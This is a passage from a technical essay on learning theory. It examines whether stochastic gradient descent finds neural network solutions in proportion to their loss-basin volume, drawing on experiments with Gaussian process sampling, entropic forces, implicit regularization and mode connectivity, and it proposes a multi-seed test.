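The experimenter would have to vary the temperature as well as the width. The growth with width that Cullen and colleagues measured could come from a fixed amount per neuron, but their formula based on singularities is also proportional to width. At p = 53, the formula predicts 79 per neuron, so the experimenter would check whether the estimate settles at that value as the temperature falls. They would also have to confine the sampler with a fixed boundary, as Ji and colleagues did, instead of a pull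 towards the trained weights.

Even if the estimate never levelled off, the same measurements could show which of two structures is typical. If both can fit the data perfectly, the difference between their free energies changes with log nβ at a rate equal to the difference between their LLC estimates. Suppose that structures A and B have equal free energies at nβ = 1. A's estimate is 10 up to nβ = 10,000 and 20 above that, while B's is always 15. B has the lower learning coefficient in the limit, but A is more probable until nβ reaches 100 million.

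## Does training pick networks in proportion to volume?

Calculating which structure is typical would predict trained networks only if training favours structures according to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strong version of this claim, that training samples the posterior. They prefer the weaker basin volume hypothesis, that only the choice between low-loss regions follows the regions' volume. At equal loss, the strong version implies the weak one. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that a posterior sample lands near a given minimum with a probability equal to the posterior weight there.

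Here "basin" means a region around a solution where the loss stays low. The word can also mean a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches that solution. With the second meaning, the claim that training picks networks in proportion to volume is nearly a tautology, because networks start at random points drawn from the reference measure. The open question is whether solutions with large low-loss regions also have large basins of attraction.

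### Why the strong claim fails inside a basin

Gradient descent can soon produce a distribution of networks very different from the posterior, even on a bowl-shaped loss with two weights. If the loss is ten times as steeply curved along the second weight as along the first, the posterior is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as wide along the first weight as along the second. If many networks start in a round Gaussian cloud and each moves downhill in tiny steps, then after time t the cloud's width has been multiplied by e^(−t) along the first weight and by e^(−10t) along the second. At t = 1 the cloud is about 8,100 times as wide along the first weight as along the second, and the ratio keeps growing.

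Adding equally strong noise in every direction would make the cloud settle into the posterior. But the noise in SGD comes from differences between batches of examples. Zhang and colleagues showed in their 2018 paper on energy and entropy that, near a minimum, the variance of this noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature. The cloud's spread in each direction depends on the noise variance divided by the curvature, so the spread is equal in every direction and the cloud ends up round where the posterior is elongated.

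Scherlis and Belrose therefore compare whole regions. For two regions A and B with similarly low loss,

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln [V(A)/V(B)] + ln [D(A)/D(B)]

Here P is the chance that training ends in a region, V is the region's volume, and D is the density of trained networks in it, relative to the reference measure. The basin claim requires the density term to be zero. Scherlis and Belrose also propose a looser claim, which only requires the density term to be smaller than the volume term. If region A has e¹⁰⁰ times the volume of region B, but trained networks are e³⁰ times as dense in B, training is still e⁷⁰ times as likely to end in A.

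Whether the looser claim holds depends on how one defines the regions. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments with binary weights, training consistently reached test accuracies other than the one with the most volume. If each region contains the networks with a given test accuracy, then the density term outweighed the volume term. However, the networks compared had the same number of training errors, but not necessarily the same loss.

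### How often SGD finds each function

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, in which Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and trained on 10,000 images until the first epoch without errors. They identified each network's function by the labels it gave 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ different functions could fit the training set. They then drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks of this kind.

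SGD and Gaussian process sampling most often produced the same functions. A few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the samples from each method, and the two methods' probabilities for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

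Mingard and colleagues suggest that functions differ in volume by so many orders of magnitude that the biases of training can't reorder them. One of their tests fits this explanation. When they randomised 20% of the training labels, the volumes were closer together, and Gaussian process sampling and training agreed much less. The functions that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the Gaussian process samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs.

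The agreement on 913 functions with clean labels is less informative than it appears. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of each function can be approximated from 100 error rates, one per image. Any two methods that tend to misclassify the same digits will agree on most of the common functions.

The Gaussian process is also a doubtful substitute for the posterior of a real network. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) points out that networks stop learning features in the infinite-width limit, and Bayesian inference reduces to regression with a fixed kernel. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares this limit to lazy training, in which the hidden layers barely change. Finite-width networks can generalise better or worse than infinite-width ones, according to work summarised in *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature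 learning effects* (2021). The match therefore shows that very wide networks trained on an easy task behave much like a Gaussian process, but it doesn't show which mechanism they use.

The main comparison also used squared error, which requires outputs close to −1 or +1, whereas Guess and Check only requires each output to have the correct sign. This difference may partly explain why the match was so close here, while Peleg and Hein found that Guess and Check did much worse than SGD.

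Training settings can also affect which functions training finds, without changing any volumes. With Adam and a cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues treat such differences as small corrections to a mainly Bayesian picture. That is reasonable for explaining why networks generalise at all, but the corrections could determine which of two mechanisms with similar volumes training finds.

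### Entropic forces

Noise can make training sensitive to volume even where the loss is constant. Consider a valley with the loss

L(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

The floor of the valley is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y. The function g(y) is the steepness of the walls. Noise at temperature T keeps x fluctuating with a variance of T/g(y). The average slope along y is therefore

½ g′(y) · T/g(y)

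which is the slope of (T/2) ln g(y). The network drifts towards smaller g, where the valley is wider, even though the floor is perfectly level. Physicists call this an entropic force. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use the same example, although their formula omits the factor of ½.

With this noise, the network eventually spends time at each y in proportion to 1/√g(y). The width of the valley is also proportional to 1/√g(y), so the drift leads to sampling by volume. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, as in SGD near a minimum, the variance of x is a constant c and the average slope is ½ c g′(y). The network still drifts towards flatter regions, but the strength of the drift no longer matches the change in volume.

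When there are many dimensions, small changes in curvature can produce large barriers. Suppose the curvature in each of 1,000 directions is 10% higher halfway between two solutions than at either end. If the noise is equal in all directions, a network is then 1.1⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ times less likely to be in a short stretch around the halfway point than in an equally long stretch near an end.

### The effective loss

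Gradient descent also favours gentle slopes because its steps have a finite size, even if every step uses the whole training set. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived the effect by looking for a modified loss M whose smooth downhill path passes through the points that gradient descent visits. With learning rate η and H for the matrix of second derivatives of L, the calculation is:

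1. One step of gradient descent leads from θ to θ − η∇L.
2. Following the smooth path on M for a time η leads to θ − η∇M + (η²/2)H∇L, ignoring terms of order η³.
3. The two end points agree if ∇M = ∇L + (η/2)H∇L.
4. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the modified loss is

M = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

We can check this on a quadratic loss with one weight, using a learning rate of 0.2 divided by the curvature. One step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 0.8. The smooth path on the original loss multiplies it by 0.819, and the path on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.803, which is closer to the gradient descent step.

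*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to SGD by averaging over the order of the batches. If there are m batches with losses L₁ to L_m, the extra term becomes the average of (η/4)‖∇L_k‖² over them. It penalises both a steep slope in the overall loss and differences between the batches' gradients. Adding this term to the loss improved test accuracy when the learning rate was small, which suggests that the term itself helps generalisation.

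But the effective loss doesn't make training sample networks in proportion to volume. If a network fits every example exactly, all the batch gradients are zero and the extra term vanishes. The term can affect which solution training reaches, but it can't then move the network along a valley of exact solutions. Barrett and Dherin also note that it doesn't help gradient descent escape local minima.

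In their example, a model with two weights outputs abx, and any pair with the right product fits the single data point. Larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller a² + b², where the valley is wider. All these solutions compute the same function, so the bias selected among equivalent weight settings. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) proved that the extra term removes almost every continuous symmetry of the loss, such as the rescaling of ReLU neurons, but keeps discrete ones such as swapping neurons. They call the extra term an effective entropy, although it measures gradient size, not the logarithm of a volume.

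The size of the effect is also uncertain at practical settings, because Smith and colleagues assume that mη, the number of batches times the learning rate, is small. But with 50,000 images, batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, it is about 20. For Adam, the corresponding term has a different form, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that it typically hinders the reduction of gradients instead of encouraging it.

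### Confinement between solutions

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for entropic forces in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained networks from different random seeds and searched for low-loss paths between the solutions. The loss was often lower along these paths than at their ends, but the curvature rose towards the middle, both in the steepest direction and summed over all directions.

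They tested whether this rise affected training by placing networks partway along a path and running SGD, returning the weights to the path every 15 steps. The networks moved back to the nearest end, even when this raised the loss. They moved faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if noise caused the drift. Adam and SGD with momentum strengthened the effect. When the weights were not regularly returned to the path, the networks moved off in other directions, so the experiment measures the force along one path, not a complete barrier around a solution.

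The same researchers also trained pairs of networks on identical batches until a chosen epoch, then gave each network its own batch order. When the pairs split early, a loss barrier lay on the straight line between the final networks. As the split was moved later, the loss barrier disappeared first, while a bump in curvature remained. Training therefore seems to settle on a region early, and entropic forces then help keep the network there.

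This makes it less likely that training reaches equilibrium, where the time spent in each region would match its posterior weight. Noise moves a network towards the wider parts of its current region, but it also discourages crossings to other regions, because the network would have to pass through a narrow part of the landscape. The network may therefore never reach a larger region elsewhere. Earlier evidence also points away from equilibrium. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017) found signs of non-equilibrium behaviour in deep networks, and Zhang concluded from the spiral experiments that trained networks were not in the equilibrium state.

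Volume could still matter even if training doesn't reach equilibrium. Mingard and colleagues compare training to the evolution of RNA molecules, where mutation tends to reach common shapes first because more sequences produce them. Training that stops as soon as it fits the data might favour large regions for the same reason. This argument holds only if large regions are also easy to reach.

### Better solutions that training doesn't find

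In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko tested the basin claim by comparing networks trained on different amounts of data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is a solution of the small problem too. Yet training on 60 images never produced one of these better solutions. The resulting networks had a test accuracy of about 68%, compared with about 98% for networks trained on the full dataset.

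The researchers used the ray method to measure the volume around each network, counting parameter settings whose loss on the small training set stayed below 0.1. Networks trained on the small set had the larger volumes, and this held at other loss thresholds. More data shrank every region, but those around poor solutions shrank faster, so regions that had been relatively small became relatively large. The pattern also held on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets.

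The basin claim predicts this result, but the result isn't strong evidence for it. Sixty images contain little information about which of the many good solutions to approach, so almost any training method would miss them. The measurements also have the weaknesses of the ray method. Fan and colleagues scaled their random directions by the size of the weights, so they did not measure volume under the initialisation distribution.

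In modular addition and a spiral classification task, the trained networks sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many such small regions may together have a large volume. This is possible, as structure B and its 50 variants showed, but they did not count the regions, so the basin claim is consistent with either result.

During grokking, the measured volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose. This seems to conflict with the lower learning coefficients that Cullen and colleagues measured after grokking, and with the high entropy of generalising networks in the sampling experiments on arithmetic, but the three methods measure different quantities. The learning coefficient is an exponent, not a volume. The sampling experiments add up all networks with the same loss and accuracy, while the ray method covers only the region around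 one network. A generalising solution could therefore occupy a small region of its own and still belong to the largest class.

### The path into a solution

The essay *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* argues that a solution's immediate surroundings are a poor guide to how often training finds it. Its example is a plain with two craters whose lowest points look identical from close by. A long valley leads down into one crater, while the other is isolated. Gradient descent will end in the first crater far more often, because the valley channels networks into it from a much larger area.

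For example, suppose a structure needs ten weights to take particular values, and gradient descent can find each value only if the weight starts in the right 1% of its range. If the loss falls only when all ten weights are nearly right, the chance of a suitable start is 10⁻²⁰. If getting a particular five right already lowers the loss and leads to the other five, the chance is 10⁻¹⁰. Both solutions can have the same volume at the bottom of the loss landscape, but training would favour mechanisms that it can assemble from individually useful parts.

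The essay also argues that similar losses across seeds don't show that training finds the best possible solutions. If each of many useful structures has some chance of forming, every network will contain roughly the same number of them, and the losses will be similar even though no network is optimal. As evidence, the writer cites experiments in which researchers train a large network, keep only a small part of it, and retrain that part from a new random start. The retrained part typically reaches a much worse loss than it is capable of. The writer is about 95% confident in most of these claims, but offers no theorem or measurement of how much the training path matters in general.

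Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who works on singular learning theory, replied that the argument seems to imply that the training path matters a lot in weight space but very little in function space. He also said that nobody now equates SGD with Bayesian learning outside toy models. If he is right, volume could predict which functions trained networks learn but not how they compute them. The Picbreeder comparison and the superposition model, in which SGD stopped at pentagons where the posterior favoured hexagons, both show that the training path can affect internal structure.

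### A direct test over many seeds

The evidence supports a limited form of the basin claim. Training appears to avoid functions with vastly less volume than the alternatives, at least in very wide networks on easy tasks, and noise biases training towards the wider parts of a region. The evidence doesn't support exact proportionality, and it gives little reason to expect volume to determine which of several mechanisms of similar volume a network learns.

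The two-neuron student would allow a direct test. In the earlier worked example, 41% of students start with one neuron idle, and the invented measurements put the free energy of that structure 7.7 below that of the shared one. An experimenter could train 10,000 students from random starts and classify them with the same order parameter:

| What determines the final structure | Expected share of idle students |
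|---|---|
| The structure at the start | 41% |
| Posterior weight | 99.95% |
| A path that favours shared neurons | Possibly below 41% |

An intermediate result would give the size of the density term. For example, if half of the students were idle, the two structures would be equally common, so the density term would have cancelled the advantage of 7.7. Repeating the test for several tasks would show whether the frequencies follow the volumes. If the basin claim is right, a plot of the logarithm of the frequency ratio against the difference in entropy, at equal loss, should have a slope of 1. A slope between 0 and 1 would mean that volume matters less than the claim implies.

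The experimenter should also vary the batch size and learning rate and continue some runs long after they fit the data. The shares should move towards the posterior prediction if entropic forces gradually bring the networks to equilibrium, but stay almost fixed if the early training path determines the outcome. Training copies from saved checkpoints with different batch orders would show when each network's structure was settled.

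With 10,000 seeds, this method can't measure the frequency of structures much rarer than one in 10,000. For rarer ones, Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the volume of starting points that lead to a given final behaviour. Their estimate would use the training Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the final weights respond to small changes in the initial ones. The experimenter could then compare the volume of starting points with the volume of the low-loss region.
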